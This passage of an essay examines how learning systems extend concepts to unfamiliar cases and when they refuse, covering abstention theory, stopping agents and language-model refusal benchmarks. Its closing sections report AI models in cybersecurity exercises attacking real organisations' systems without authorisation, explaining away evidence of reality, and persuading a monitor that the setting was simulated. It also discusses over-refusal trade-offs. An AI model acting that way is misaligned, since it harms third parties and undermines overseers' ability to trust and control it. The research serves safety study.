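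This is a good answer to the blockchain example, but it doesn't help when a relevant change leaves a good argument for each candidate. Suppose a hospital system has learned to do what is good for patients from cases in which every patient wanted the treatment that would keep them alive. "Keep the patient alive" and "do what the patient wants" both fit these cases. Then a patient refuses a ventilator she needs to survive. The two candidates now favor opposite actions, and a compromise, such as ventilating her every other day, would neither keep her alive nor respect her refusal, so the system has to choose between them or ask which to follow.

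A system that knew some medical ethics would have less difficulty, because it would know that a competent adult may refuse treatment. Armstrong regards asking a human as a practical stopgap and thinks a bigger challenge is getting the right extension among the candidates at all. He believes, but says he has not proved, that a system with a good world model would find "actual happy people" among the simpler explanations of its training videos, well ahead of stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons.

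### Trusting current models with ordinary concepts

Large language models have learned a lot about human concepts from what people have written, so they may have the right candidates from the start. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues this in a 2025 essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He points out that models have to learn what "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" mean early in training, and that fairly basic methods then produce good behaviour that carries over fairly well, but not perfectly, to inputs unlike those in training. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who treats a model's strange failures as evidence should also count the many unfamiliar cases it handles sensibly.

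He also argues that a model doesn't have to draw the boundary exactly where people would. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would make, and a carefully altered picture can fool them, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use. Similarly, a model with a slightly odd concept of "burrito" could still get nearly all orders right, including new ones. A rule that made it refuse every unfamiliar order would then prevent a few mistakes but make the model much less useful.

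Carlsmith acknowledges that the main weakness in this argument is that a system can know what a concept means without being motivated by it. A model may be able to explain why poisoned food isn't harmless even though training rewarded it for something else that usually accompanied harmlessness. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) measures how much this kind of mismatch can matter when a system learns from people's preferences. Its models predicted the preferred response 86.0 per cent of the time in the training environment, where some misleading features helped to identify it. When those features carried no information, accuracy fell to 71.0 per cent. These models are much simpler than a large language model, so the size of the drop may not carry over.

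*Selective Tie Learning* addressed the problem by adding examples labelled as ties. With 100 well-chosen ties, accuracy without the misleading clues rose to 80.2 per cent. A less selective method needed 300 ties to reach that level. With all the available ties, accuracy without the clues reached 81.1 per cent, while accuracy in the training environment fell only to 84.2 per cent. A little human guidance can therefore restore much of the lost accuracy, provided that somebody can find the right cases to label.

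*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether such lessons carry over to new kinds of misleading clue. It trained two models that handle both images and text, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a growing variety of images with misleading clues, and both improved on kinds of clue that were absent from this training. This supports the hope that a system can learn to extend concepts in general, instead of being corrected one case at a time. But both also became less accurate on ordinary images, possibly because they had previously relied on shortcuts that usually worked.

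Better knowledge of human concepts also can't settle every disagreement about how to extend them. Engineers can check a bird classifier against actual birds, but Armstrong observes that the standard for extending a value well also depends on human values, which have to be extended in turn. A persuasive explanation from the model doesn't remove this difficulty, since a capable model could produce one for each of several incompatible extensions.

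Carlsmith would limit how far a model's judgment is trusted. He thinks that if AI systems are smarter than humans and have strange motives, relying on them to turn down chances to take power would be extremely dangerous. He expects less capable systems to come first, and he wants those to have motives that rule out certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, whatever the results. Such a system could use judgment to decide what counts as a burrito and still refuse some actions outright.

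## How much refusal follows from unfamiliarity

The critics argue that a cautious system must refuse more as its cases become less familiar. Learning theorists have studied mathematical versions of this claim and found that refusals may rise with novelty, but how fast they must rise depends on what the system can assume about the concept.

The results use the *total variation distance*, which a burrito shop's orders can illustrate. Last month 50 per cent of orders were for beef, 30 per cent for chicken and 20 per cent for beans, and the system learned that all three are acceptable. This month the shares are 40, 20 and 20 per cent, and the other 20 per cent of orders are for jackfruit. The distance between the two months is the sum of all the increases in share. Only jackfruit's share increased, so the distance is 0.2. It would be 0 if the shares had stayed the same and 1 if the two months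 had no filling in common.

The version space, the set of candidate concepts that fit every label so far, might contain "any filling" and "beef, chicken or beans only". These disagree only about jackfruit, so a system that acts only when all the candidates agree will refuse the jackfruit orders, which are a fifth of this month's total.

### A ceiling on refusals

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, studied a system that receives labelled old cases and a batch of unlabelled new ones. It has to answer few of the new cases wrongly and refuse few of the old ones. The limit on refusing old cases prevents the system from avoiding all errors by refusing everything. They set no absolute limit on refusing new cases because no such limit is possible. If every old case were identical and every new one different, the system might have no basis for answering any of the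 new ones.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier on the labelled old cases.
2. It looks for a rival classifier that gives the same answers on the old cases but different answers on as many of the new ones as possible.
3. It refuses every case on which the two disagree.
4. It repeats the search on the remaining cases until no rival disagrees about more than a small share of the new ones.

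The true concept is one of the possible rivals, so if the classifier were still wrong about many of the remaining cases, the search would have found the true concept and Rejectron would have refused those cases. Armstrong's ACE algorithm also looks for classifiers that disagree, but it keeps them as candidate meanings, while Rejectron uses the disagreement only to decide what to refuse.

The number of examples this takes depends on the *VC dimension* of the candidate concepts, which is the size of the largest set of cases that they can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rules of the form "at least *t*" and 2 for intervals on a line. For intervals, 10,000 labelled examples and 10,000 unlabelled new cases guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system refuses at most 13 per cent of old cases and wrongly answers at most 26 per cent of new ones. With a million of each, the figures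 fall to 1.5 and 3.1 per cent. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real system may do much better.

A limit on old refusals also gives a limit on new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for any rule about what to refuse,

refusals on new cases ≤ refusals on old cases + total variation distance.

To see why, suppose we turn last month's list of orders into this month's by changing as few orders as possible. At a distance of 0.2, one order in five has to change. The system refuses an order on the new list only if the order changed or the system would have refused it on the old list too.

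If the system refuses 2 per cent of old cases, it can refuse at most 12 per cent of new ones at a distance of 0.1, and at most 92 per cent at 0.9. At a distance of 1 the formula gives 102 per cent, so it sets no limit. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) prove a similar upper bound for agents that act step by step in *Learning When to Stop*.

The formula sets a ceiling, and actual refusals can be far below it. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give the example of old cases spread evenly from 0 to 1 and new ones spread evenly from 0 to ½. The distance between the two distributions is 0.5, even though the system has met cases like all the new ones before. Cases between 0 and ½ are now twice as common as they were, so a system that refused 2 per cent of old cases will refuse at most 4 per cent of new ones, far below the formula's ceiling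 of 52 per cent.

The refusal rate was also below the ceiling in an experiment by Goldwasser and colleagues. They trained SelectiveNet, an existing neural network that can refuse to answer, on eight handwritten lower-case letters, then tested it on a set in which half the letters were capitals. It refused 21 per cent of letters when tested on lower-case letters alone and 46 per cent of the mixed set. If capitals never look like lower-case letters, the distance is 0.5 and the ceiling is 71 per cent. Assuming that it refused lower-case letters at the same rate in both sets, it answered about 29 per cent of the capitals. Its error rate on the mixed set was below 1 per cent, so some capitals were evidently similar enough to the lower-case letters for the network to identify them correctly.

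Some cautious methods refuse far more than the ceiling allows. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, point out that earlier methods for accepting or rejecting a whole batch could reject all of it after a tiny shift. The ceiling doesn't cover these methods because they can't reject only part of a batch. A shop using one might close because one customer in a thousand had ordered jackfruit. The paralysis would come from the method rather than the amount of novelty.

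### What forces a refusal

Suppose each case is a number, and a system knows that every number from 0 to 10 belongs to the concept. New cases are spread evenly from *s* to *s* + 10, so a larger *s* means more novelty. The system answers only when every candidate concept that fits its examples gives the same answer. The table shows how many new cases it refuses under three assumptions about the concept.

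| New cases | Distance | The concept may be any interval | Any interval up to 15 long | "At least *t*", for some *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 to 12 | 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 to 15 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 to 20 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 15 to 25 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the concept may be any interval, it could stop at 10 or continue to a million. The system then refuses a share *s*/10 of new cases until *s* reaches 10, and all of them after that. This refusal rate equals the ceiling, so the critics are right about this system.

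A system given the same examples and new cases as the interval learner never refuses, however large *s* becomes, if its concept must have the form "at least *t*". Since 0 belongs to the concept, *t* can't be above 0, so every number larger than 0 must belong to it too.

The assumption helps only when the new cases shift upward. If they ran from −5 to 5, the learner that assumes "at least *t*" would refuse half of them, because *t* could be anywhere below 0. So two shifts of the same size can have opposite effects on the same system.

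In the middle column, refusals rise and then fall. An interval that contains 0 to 10 and is at most 15 long can't reach beyond 15, so the system can rule out everything past that point. It stops refusing there, but it answers only "no". If its job is to make things that fit the concept, it is as useless there as a system that refuses everything. A low refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of usefulness unless some of the answers are "yes".

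If the system assumes nothing about the concept, the concept could be any set of numbers, and the system would have to refuse every number it hadn't seen. So whether novelty leads to paralysis depends on how much structure the system may assume. A conservative learner deliberately gives up much of this structure by preferring "from 0 to 10" to the simpler "at least 0". The critics' argument is strongest against a learner that keeps this preference even when it has good reason to believe the wider rule.

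Engineers face the same choice when deciding which cases a neural network should refuse. Many existing methods refuse cases far from the training data, but a painting of a cat may be unlike any training photograph and still be easy to recognise. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, show that the best rule compares how likely a case is among those the network gets right with how likely it is among those it gets wrong. They built scores that compare each case with training examples the network classified correctly and with those it misclassified. These scores outperformed existing methods on image and language tasks in which the inputs had changed but the categories had not. But they also depend on an assumption, that new mistakes will resemble old ones.

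### Refusing every case in doubt

The learners in the table refuse whenever two candidate concepts disagree. Kalai and Kanade warn that this can mean refusing every new case even when nothing has changed. Suppose a shop knows that at most one of billions of possible recipes is bad. Any recipe it hasn't tried could be the bad one. A system that refuses every case in doubt will turn down every order that isn't an exact repeat, even though customers are ordering just as they did before.

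Kalai and Kanade assign a loss of α to each refusal, 1 to each mistake and 0 to each correct answer. In the earlier rule for when to act, α corresponds to 1/(1 + *L*), which is 0.1 when *L* is 9. Their algorithm considers the whole batch of new cases and chooses which ones to refuse so as to minimize its total loss under the worst concept that fits the old labels.

If the shop receives 1,000 orders for 1,000 different untried recipes and α is 0.1, refusing them all counts as 100 mistakes. Filling them all leads to at most one mistake, because only one recipe can be bad, so the algorithm fills them. If 500 of the orders are for the same untried recipe, filling those could lead to 500 mistakes, while refusing them counts as 50, so the algorithm refuses them and fills the rest. It can distinguish the two cases only because it processes the orders together. Goldwasser and colleagues point out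 that repeated cases matter in practice, because a spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send it again and again.

A lower penalty for refusals, which corresponds to a higher *L*, can bring the paralysis back. If α is 0.0001, the total penalty for refusing all 1,000 different orders is only 0.1, which is less than the possible penalty for a single mistake, so the algorithm refuses them all. The orders are no less familiar than before, so the stakes cause the paralysis in this example.

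Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss per case is at most

α × total variation distance + 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*,

where *d* is the VC dimension and *n* is the number of labelled examples, with an equal number of new cases. The last term is the price of learning from a limited number of examples. For intervals and 10,000 examples it is about 0.006. With α at 0.1, the bound is 0.056 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.106 at a distance of 1.

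Refusing everything would give a loss of 0.1. When old and new cases have nothing in common, the theorem therefore guarantees no better result than a system could achieve by always refusing. This offers some reassurance to people who think lost value is the smaller risk, since novelty alone can't make the expected loss much higher than it would be under total refusal. It won't reassure critics who say total refusal loses too much value, because they would set α much higher.

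### Learners that know what they know

A system can do better if somebody answers its questions. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) defined a strict version of this kind of learning, in which an adversary may choose every case. The system must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it then learns the answer. It must keep the number of times it says "I don't know" below a fixed limit, and its chance of ever answering wrongly below a level the designer sets.

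If the list of candidate concepts is finite and the answers are reliable, the system can ask about a case whenever the remaining candidates classify it differently. Each answer rules out at least one candidate, so a system that starts with n candidates asks at most n − 1 questions. With Yudkowsky's four rules in the number game, it asks at most three, even if the later numbers have a thousand digits.

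Li and colleagues use the example of a bar to show how much the list matters. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who these two are. With 20 regulars there are more than a million possible groups, and an owner who assumed nothing might have to ask about every one. But there are only 380 ways to choose a troublemaker and a peacemaker, so 379 questions are enough.

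In another of their examples, a traveller learns the costs of roads. Three numbers describe each road, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The traveller has seen a road described as (1, 1, 1) that costs 3 and one described as (1, 0, 0) that costs 1. The traveller can therefore be certain that a new road described as (0, 1, 1) costs 2, because its description is the first minus the second. The known costs don't determine the cost of (0, 0, 1), so the traveller has to ask. After that, the traveller knows all three weights and never needs to ask again.

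Many other concepts need an enormous number of questions. Li and colleagues mention concepts that consist of a list of required features, such as "cooked, wrapped and free of nuts". If there are *n* possible features, a learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" roughly 2^(*n*/2) times, which is about a million times for 40 features. A learner that says "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, which is 41 for the same 40 features.

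This comparison favours conservative concepts. Because the system says "yes" only when it is sure, it would never make a bad burrito, and its mistakes, at most 41, would all be good burritos it wrongly left out. But this result requires somebody to tell the system each time its "no" was wrong, and people rarely check what a system could have made but didn't. It also requires the concept to really be a list of required features.

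Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied how many fewer questions a learner needs if it is allowed a few mistakes. Their learner follows the majority of the remaining candidates when the minority is small, and otherwise asks. If the majority is wrong, the mistake eliminates most of the candidates. Starting from a million candidates, a learner allowed no mistakes can need 999,999 questions. With one mistake allowed, about 1,400 are enough. With two it needs at most 300, and with five at most 60.

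They also show that the larger figure is sometimes unavoidable, even for a concept as simple as "from 0 to *a*". Suppose the safe limit for a preservative may be any whole number up to a million, and each new burrito contains one unit more than the last. Each approval then removes only one candidate limit, so slow drift makes the system ask at every step. Allowing one mistake would avoid nearly all of these questions, which is worthwhile if a mistake would only spoil a lunch, but not if it could kill someone.

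In *Reliable prediction*, jessicat (2016) considers using this kind of learning for AI safety, to predict how humans would answer questions when one wrong prediction could be catastrophic. According to the article, it is hard to show that such learning works for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. Ordinary human concepts are almost certainly more complicated than that.

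### Strange cases mixed in with ordinary ones

Work published in 2026 gives more exact answers for a system that receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. In this model, ordinary cases come from a fixed source, and an adversary may insert any number of others. Nobody tells the system which cases are inserted. The system is penalized for every mistake and for refusing ordinary cases, but not for refusing inserted ones.

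Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first general guarantee for a system that doesn't know beforehand what ordinary cases look like. It covers every class of concepts with a finite VC dimension, if the adversary chooses its cases in advance. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, then showed that over *T* cases, the system can keep its mistakes to about *T*^α and its refusals of ordinary cases to about *d* × *T*^(1−α), where α is now a setting between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. They proved that, for some concepts, no system can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

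For a million cases and a VC dimension of 1, this allows about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 needless refusals, ignoring constant factors. Reducing the mistakes to about 32 raises the needless refusals to about 32,000. A system that knows exactly how ordinary cases are distributed makes at most 96 mistakes in a million cases and refuses only two ordinary ones on average, even with a VC dimension of 2. A good description of ordinary cases can therefore prevent thousands of refusals. A factory owner is more likely to have such a description than the designer of a general assistant.

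The theorem doesn't limit how many of the inserted cases the system refuses. If nearly all the cases it meets are inserted, the system can satisfy the theorem and still refuse nearly everything. But the theorem does show that meeting many unfamiliar cases need not make the system worse at handling familiar ones.

Blanchard and colleagues also note that no system can limit its mistakes to a finite number on rules of the form "at least *t*" if an adversary chooses every case. The adversary can keep presenting numbers between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", and these may all be very close to familiar numbers. In the earlier table, the system handled distant numbers easily under the same assumption because they were far from the uncertain part of the boundary. A case's distance from the examples can therefore matter less than whether the candidates disagree about it.

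Computing power sets another limit, because a rule with few refusals may exist without any practical way to find it. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, studied halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted features and answer "yes" above some total. They proved that refusing individual cases and refusing whole batches are equally hard to compute when nothing is known about how the old cases are distributed. Researchers already had strong reasons to think that no fast algorithm could refuse individual cases for halfspaces, and those reasons now apply to refusing whole batches too.

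There are two known ways around this. Goel and colleagues found much faster algorithms for training data that follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve. Klivans and colleagues found one that makes no such assumption but can request labels for cases it chooses before it receives the new ones. The second result supports having supervisors widen the boundary, since asking them questions can make a problem easier to compute as well as supply missing facts. But the supervisor has to be able to label any artificial case the algorithm chooses.

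### What licenses the assumption

Choosing between an interval and "at least *t*" requires a reason from outside the old examples, because a million more labels from 0 to 10 would fit both equally well.

Knowledge of how things work can justify assumptions about a concept's structure. For most poisons, a larger dose is at least as harmful as a smaller one. A system given this rule and evidence that 10 units are safe can accept 5 units without asking, but it still has to ask about 20. Nobody has a comparable law for concepts such as "fair" or "good for the patient", so a designer who assumes they have a simple structure is mostly relying on judgment.

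Li and colleagues require a learner to stay within its limit on "I don't know"s even if the true concept is not on its list, but its answers may then be wrong. If some roads carry a toll that isn't a weighted sum of the three numbers, the traveller will stop asking at the same point as before and will be confident about the wrong costs. A low refusal rate can therefore be a sign that the system has learned a concept well, or that its designers assumed too much.

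Even a nearly true assumption weakens the guarantees. If the best available rule is wrong about 2 per cent of cases, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no system can guarantee to keep both its errors on new cases and its refusals of old ones below 5 per cent. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a method whose error on the new cases it accepts is at most roughly

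(λ + training error) / η,

where η is the share of old cases it may refuse and λ measures how badly the best single rule fits the old and new cases together. If λ and the training error are both 1 per cent, allowing 10 per cent refusals gives an error of at most 20 per cent. If the designer allows only 2 per cent refusals, the limit rises to 100 per cent and guarantees nothing.

These theorems also assume that the concept stays the same while the cases change. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a filter for illegal images. If the law changes after training, some of the old labels become wrong, and the guarantees no longer apply.

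A supervisor can test an assumption by answering questions about distant cases. Suppose the system asks whether 1,000 belongs to the concept. If the answer is no, "at least *t*" is false. If the answer is yes, even a system that assumes only that the concept is an interval can accept everything from 0 to 1,000. One well-chosen question can therefore let the system accept many of the cases that the stronger assumption would cover, provided the concept has no gaps.

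But a system that already assumes "at least *t*" would never ask this question, because it treats the answer as certain. Its designers would have to make it check some cases that it treats as settled, much as Christiano's judge examines a random sample of burritos. Three hundred random checks would probably expose an assumption that fails in 1 per cent of such cases, but would probably miss one that fails in 0.1 per cent.

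## What agents that stop do when conditions change

An agent that acts step by step has a harder problem than a classifier, because one wrong step can take it into situations that none of its examples cover. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel et al.) studies agents that learn by imitating an expert and may stop partway through a task. The agent starts with recordings of the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took in a training environment. It also has recordings of the same expert in a new environment, but without the actions. A car company would be in this position if it had full steering data from its own fleet but only public dashcam footage from other cities.

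A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each situation. Suppose a delivery robot has watched an expert in a building where a red line runs along the left-hand wall of every corridor. "Follow the red line" and "keep to the left-hand wall" both match everything the expert did. The robot follows the line and uses the other policy as a check. In a new building the line crosses to the right-hand wall, so the two policies give different directions and the robot stops.

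The algorithm, SeqRejectron, extends Rejectron from single cases to whole tasks:

1. It finds the policies that match every action in the labelled demonstrations.
2. It picks one of them, the base policy, to control the agent.
3. It uses the recordings from the new environment to choose a few of the others as *validators*. At least one validator should usually depart from the base policy no later than the expert would.
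4. It lets the agent act until a validator would choose a different action, and then stops it.

### What the theory promises

Goel and colleagues allow the agent to stop in only a small share of training episodes. In the new environment, it must perform nearly as well as the expert until it stops. But an agent could meet both requirements and still stop at the first step of every episode there. The theory limits the damage an agent does before it stops but doesn't guarantee that the agent will be useful when conditions change.

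A few validators are enough, however long the task is. Suppose someone draws 20 policies at random from the same source and notes when each first departs from the base policy. Each has at most a 1 in 20 chance of departing before all the others. So if one is the expert's and the other 19 are validators, the agent stops too late at most 5 per cent of the time. The expert's policy isn't a random draw, but Goel and colleagues use the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to show that some way of choosing validators achieves the same limit whichever matching policy is the expert's.

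The method can still need a great deal of data. With a million candidate policies and a million recordings from each environment, the theorem guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the agent stops in at most about 14 per cent of training episodes. Its loss also exceeds the expert's by at most about 14 per cent of the highest possible loss in an episode.

Some policies choose actions at random, so a single difference between them means little. For these, SeqRejectron adds up a measure of how far apart the two policies' probabilities are at each step, the squared Hellinger distance:

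1 − Σ √(*p*ₐ*q*ₐ),

where *p*ₐ and *q*ₐ are the probabilities that the two policies give to action *a*. If one policy brakes half of the time and the other 55 per cent of the time, each step adds about 0.00125. With a limit of 0.05, the agent stops after 40 such steps. If the second policy brakes 90 per cent of the time, the first step adds more than 0.1 and the agent stops at once.

The total variation distance also sets a ceiling on how often these agents refuse, but the distance now compares whole episodes. One unfamiliar step makes a whole episode unfamiliar, so the distance can approach 1 as episodes get longer. For long tasks, the ceiling may therefore be too high to keep the agent from stopping almost every time.

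### Tests in five simulated environments

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version of SeqRejectron on a pendulum that the agent must swing upright, three Atari games and a two-legged walking robot. They trained each expert in the original and changed conditions, but gave the learner only 30 demonstrations, all from the original conditions. They ran each experiment eight times, with 100 episodes in each condition.

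When the agent stopped, the expert took over and finished the episode. Let *E* be the expert's average score in the changed conditions, *B* the base policy's score if it never stops, and *S* the agent's score with handovers. The agent recovers a share (*S* − *B*)/(*E* − *B*) of the gap between the base policy and the expert. The researchers chose the stopping limit without looking at scores in the changed conditions, and aimed for handovers in at most 5 per cent of training episodes.

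| Environment | Change | Share of gap recovered | Training episodes with a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

An agent that handed over a random 5 per cent of episodes at the start would recover about 5 per cent of the gap. Even in BipedalWalker, the agents recovered far more than that, so they chose when to stop much better than chance.

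However, the share recovered doesn't measure how much of the work the agent did. An agent that handed over to the expert at the first step of every changed episode would recover 100 per cent of the gap. In Pendulum, a single well-chosen validator disagreed with the base policy in 96 per cent of the changed episodes, so the expert may have finished most of them. Two agents could recover the whole gap while one saved the expert 10 per cent of the work and the other 80 per cent. Critics of conservative systems care about that saving, and these results don't show how large it was.

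Choosing validators carefully made a clear difference only in Pendulum, where SeqRejectron left 0.2 per cent of the gap and a random set of validators left 27 per cent. In the other environments, a random set did about as well. Whether the candidates could disagree mattered more. In one version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training situation, so policies that learned only from those demonstrations never disagreed enough to stop the agent.

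In BipedalWalker, policies of this kind recovered 16 per cent of the gap. Candidates that the researchers had also trained to differ from the base policy on the new recordings recovered 51 per cent. Armstrong's ACE algorithm similarly trains its classifiers to disagree. If candidates all learned from the same narrow demonstrations, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a situation is familiar.

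### Mild changes, a shove and late handovers

SeqRejectron helped less when the changes were mild. When the researchers cut the walking robot's torque to 60 per cent instead of 40, or added wind, SeqRejectron recovered only 11 to 14 per cent of the gap. Across seven modes of Freeway with different traffic speeds, it recovered between 68 and 94 per cent, with the lowest figure in the mode closest to the training speed. A mild change can make an agent perform worse without taking it anywhere that looks unfamiliar, and then the validators disagree little.

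The researchers also gave the walking robot a single shove at the start of an episode. SeqRejectron recovered nothing, because the later situations resembled those in training. In Space Invaders, with an expert that always chose its most likely action, late handovers scored worse than letting the base policy continue, since handing over doesn't help once the position can't be saved.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a large change can make the agent stop in nearly every episode, as the critics predict. They also assume that the expert can take over at any moment with no downside. A human driver who hasn't been watching the road needs time to understand what is happening, so a handover that works in their simulations could cause an accident in traffic. Their method also needs recordings of an expert working in the new conditions. These may not exist if nobody has worked in those conditions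 yet, which limits the method's use for developing new technology.

An agent can also respond to disagreement by choosing a safer plan. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several driving models on the same expert demonstrations and had each model score every possible path. One version of their planner judges each path by the lowest score any model gives it and takes the path that does best, much as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent chooses its policy. Another version asks the expert when the models disagree too much for any path to seem safe, and learns from the answer.

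On recordings of real traffic in Boston and Singapore, this worst-case rule predicted final positions with about 9 per cent less error than a single model. The test only measured how well the rule predicted what drivers did, so it doesn't show how much safer the rule would make a car. Filos and colleagues warn that one useless model that gives every path a low score can distort a worst-case rule. They suggest softer rules that give extreme models less influence.

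### Language models that refuse too much or too little

A language model can err by refusing harmless requests or by answering requests it should refuse. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025) measured both errors in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* by making models refuse harmless topics. A model made to refuse questions about rivers, for example, should also refuse questions about the Nile but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general. Using harmless topics separates the effect of each abstention technique from that of the models' existing safety training.

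The researchers used 394 single concepts and 156 combinations, such as damage to rivers from making nylon. They tested six models and five methods, including written instructions, further training and direct changes to a model's internal activity. These are some of the results for single concepts.

| Model and method | Refuses the concept | Refuses its sub-concepts | Answers about neighbouring and broader concepts |
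|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions with examples | 99.7% | 79.6% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-2 2B, instructions with examples | 99.4% | 97.6% | 23.3% |
| Mistral 7B, instructions only | 97.4% | 87.6% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further training | 82.2% | 76.3% | 69.6% |

With the same method, GPT-4o answered a fifth of the questions about sub-concepts that it should have refused, while Gemma refused more than three quarters of the neighbouring questions that it should have answered. No method was best on every measure. Across all methods, refusal was about 19 per cent lower for sub-concepts than for the concepts themselves. Lack of knowledge explained at most 35 per cent of these failures, so in most cases the models could probably have identified the sub-concept as part of the forbidden topic.

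Narrower concepts led to more needless refusals of related questions, so designers cannot count on a precise prohibition to leave those questions unaffected. But GPT-4o wrote the test questions, which may differ from those of real users, and all the models tested are now well behind the best. The results are therefore better evidence that the trade-off exists than of any particular refusal rate in current systems.

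More recent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. One of its tests asks factual questions and lets models decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining, as a share of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

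The firm's overall score rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong answers, but it doesn't penalize refusals. This matches the earlier rule for when to act with *L* set to 1, so a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains. The table below shows the approximate results implied by the published rates and scores, and its last column shows how the ranking would change if *L* were 9.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score with *L* = 1 | Score with *L* = 9 |
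|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | −91 |

Carbon leads when mistakes matter little. With *L* at 9, Argon leads even though it declines half of the questions, and Opus 5.5 scores well below zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. This assumes that the models behave as they do now, but their developers could probably make them decline more often if mistakes mattered that much.

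Caution doesn't always reduce the number of correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at which models answered when they lacked a fact had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate back up at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These tests don't measure whether models notice that their situation has changed, which is harder to score.

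Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied changing situations more directly. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use software tools, either by imitating examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Both versions became almost perfect while the tools stayed the same, but did worse when the researchers changed the tools, their outputs or the users' requests. In one test, a tool kept its familiar name but its description now forbade anyone to use it, so an agent that still called the tool was relying on the name.

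Imitation made agents depend too much on familiar names and sequences of steps. Reinforcement learning gave agents a better grasp of what the tools did, but left them prone to "boundary blindness", a weakness in recognising tasks they can't complete. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards that focus on reaching the goal. When conditions change, such an agent errs by continuing rather than by freezing.

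### Models that explained away the signs

The same mistake has done damage outside the laboratory. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, so the models applied instructions written for a harmless exercise to real systems.

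One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1 per cent of the time. It could notice that the situation was new, but its earlier work on the task seems to have biased how it interpreted the evidence.

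Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that a company was real but still treated it as the target of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. This is a clear case of mis-extension, since nobody had authorised an attack on a real company. An internal research model did stop once it realised that its surroundings were real. But when Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped by luck.

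Anthropic also tested the effect of reminding Mythos 5 of the task's limits. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three turns earlier. In a simulated version of the incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

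These incidents are a problem for any design in which the agent alone decides whether its situation is familiar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them in July, when the company largely accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, the company thought it had relied too heavily on those statements. One of its automated monitors made a similar error when it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

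The separate copies did better when they saw the evidence without the history of the task. A designer could use such copies as validators, but the copies would also have to recognise genuine simulations, or they would halt ordinary exercises.

### An experiment with rising novelty

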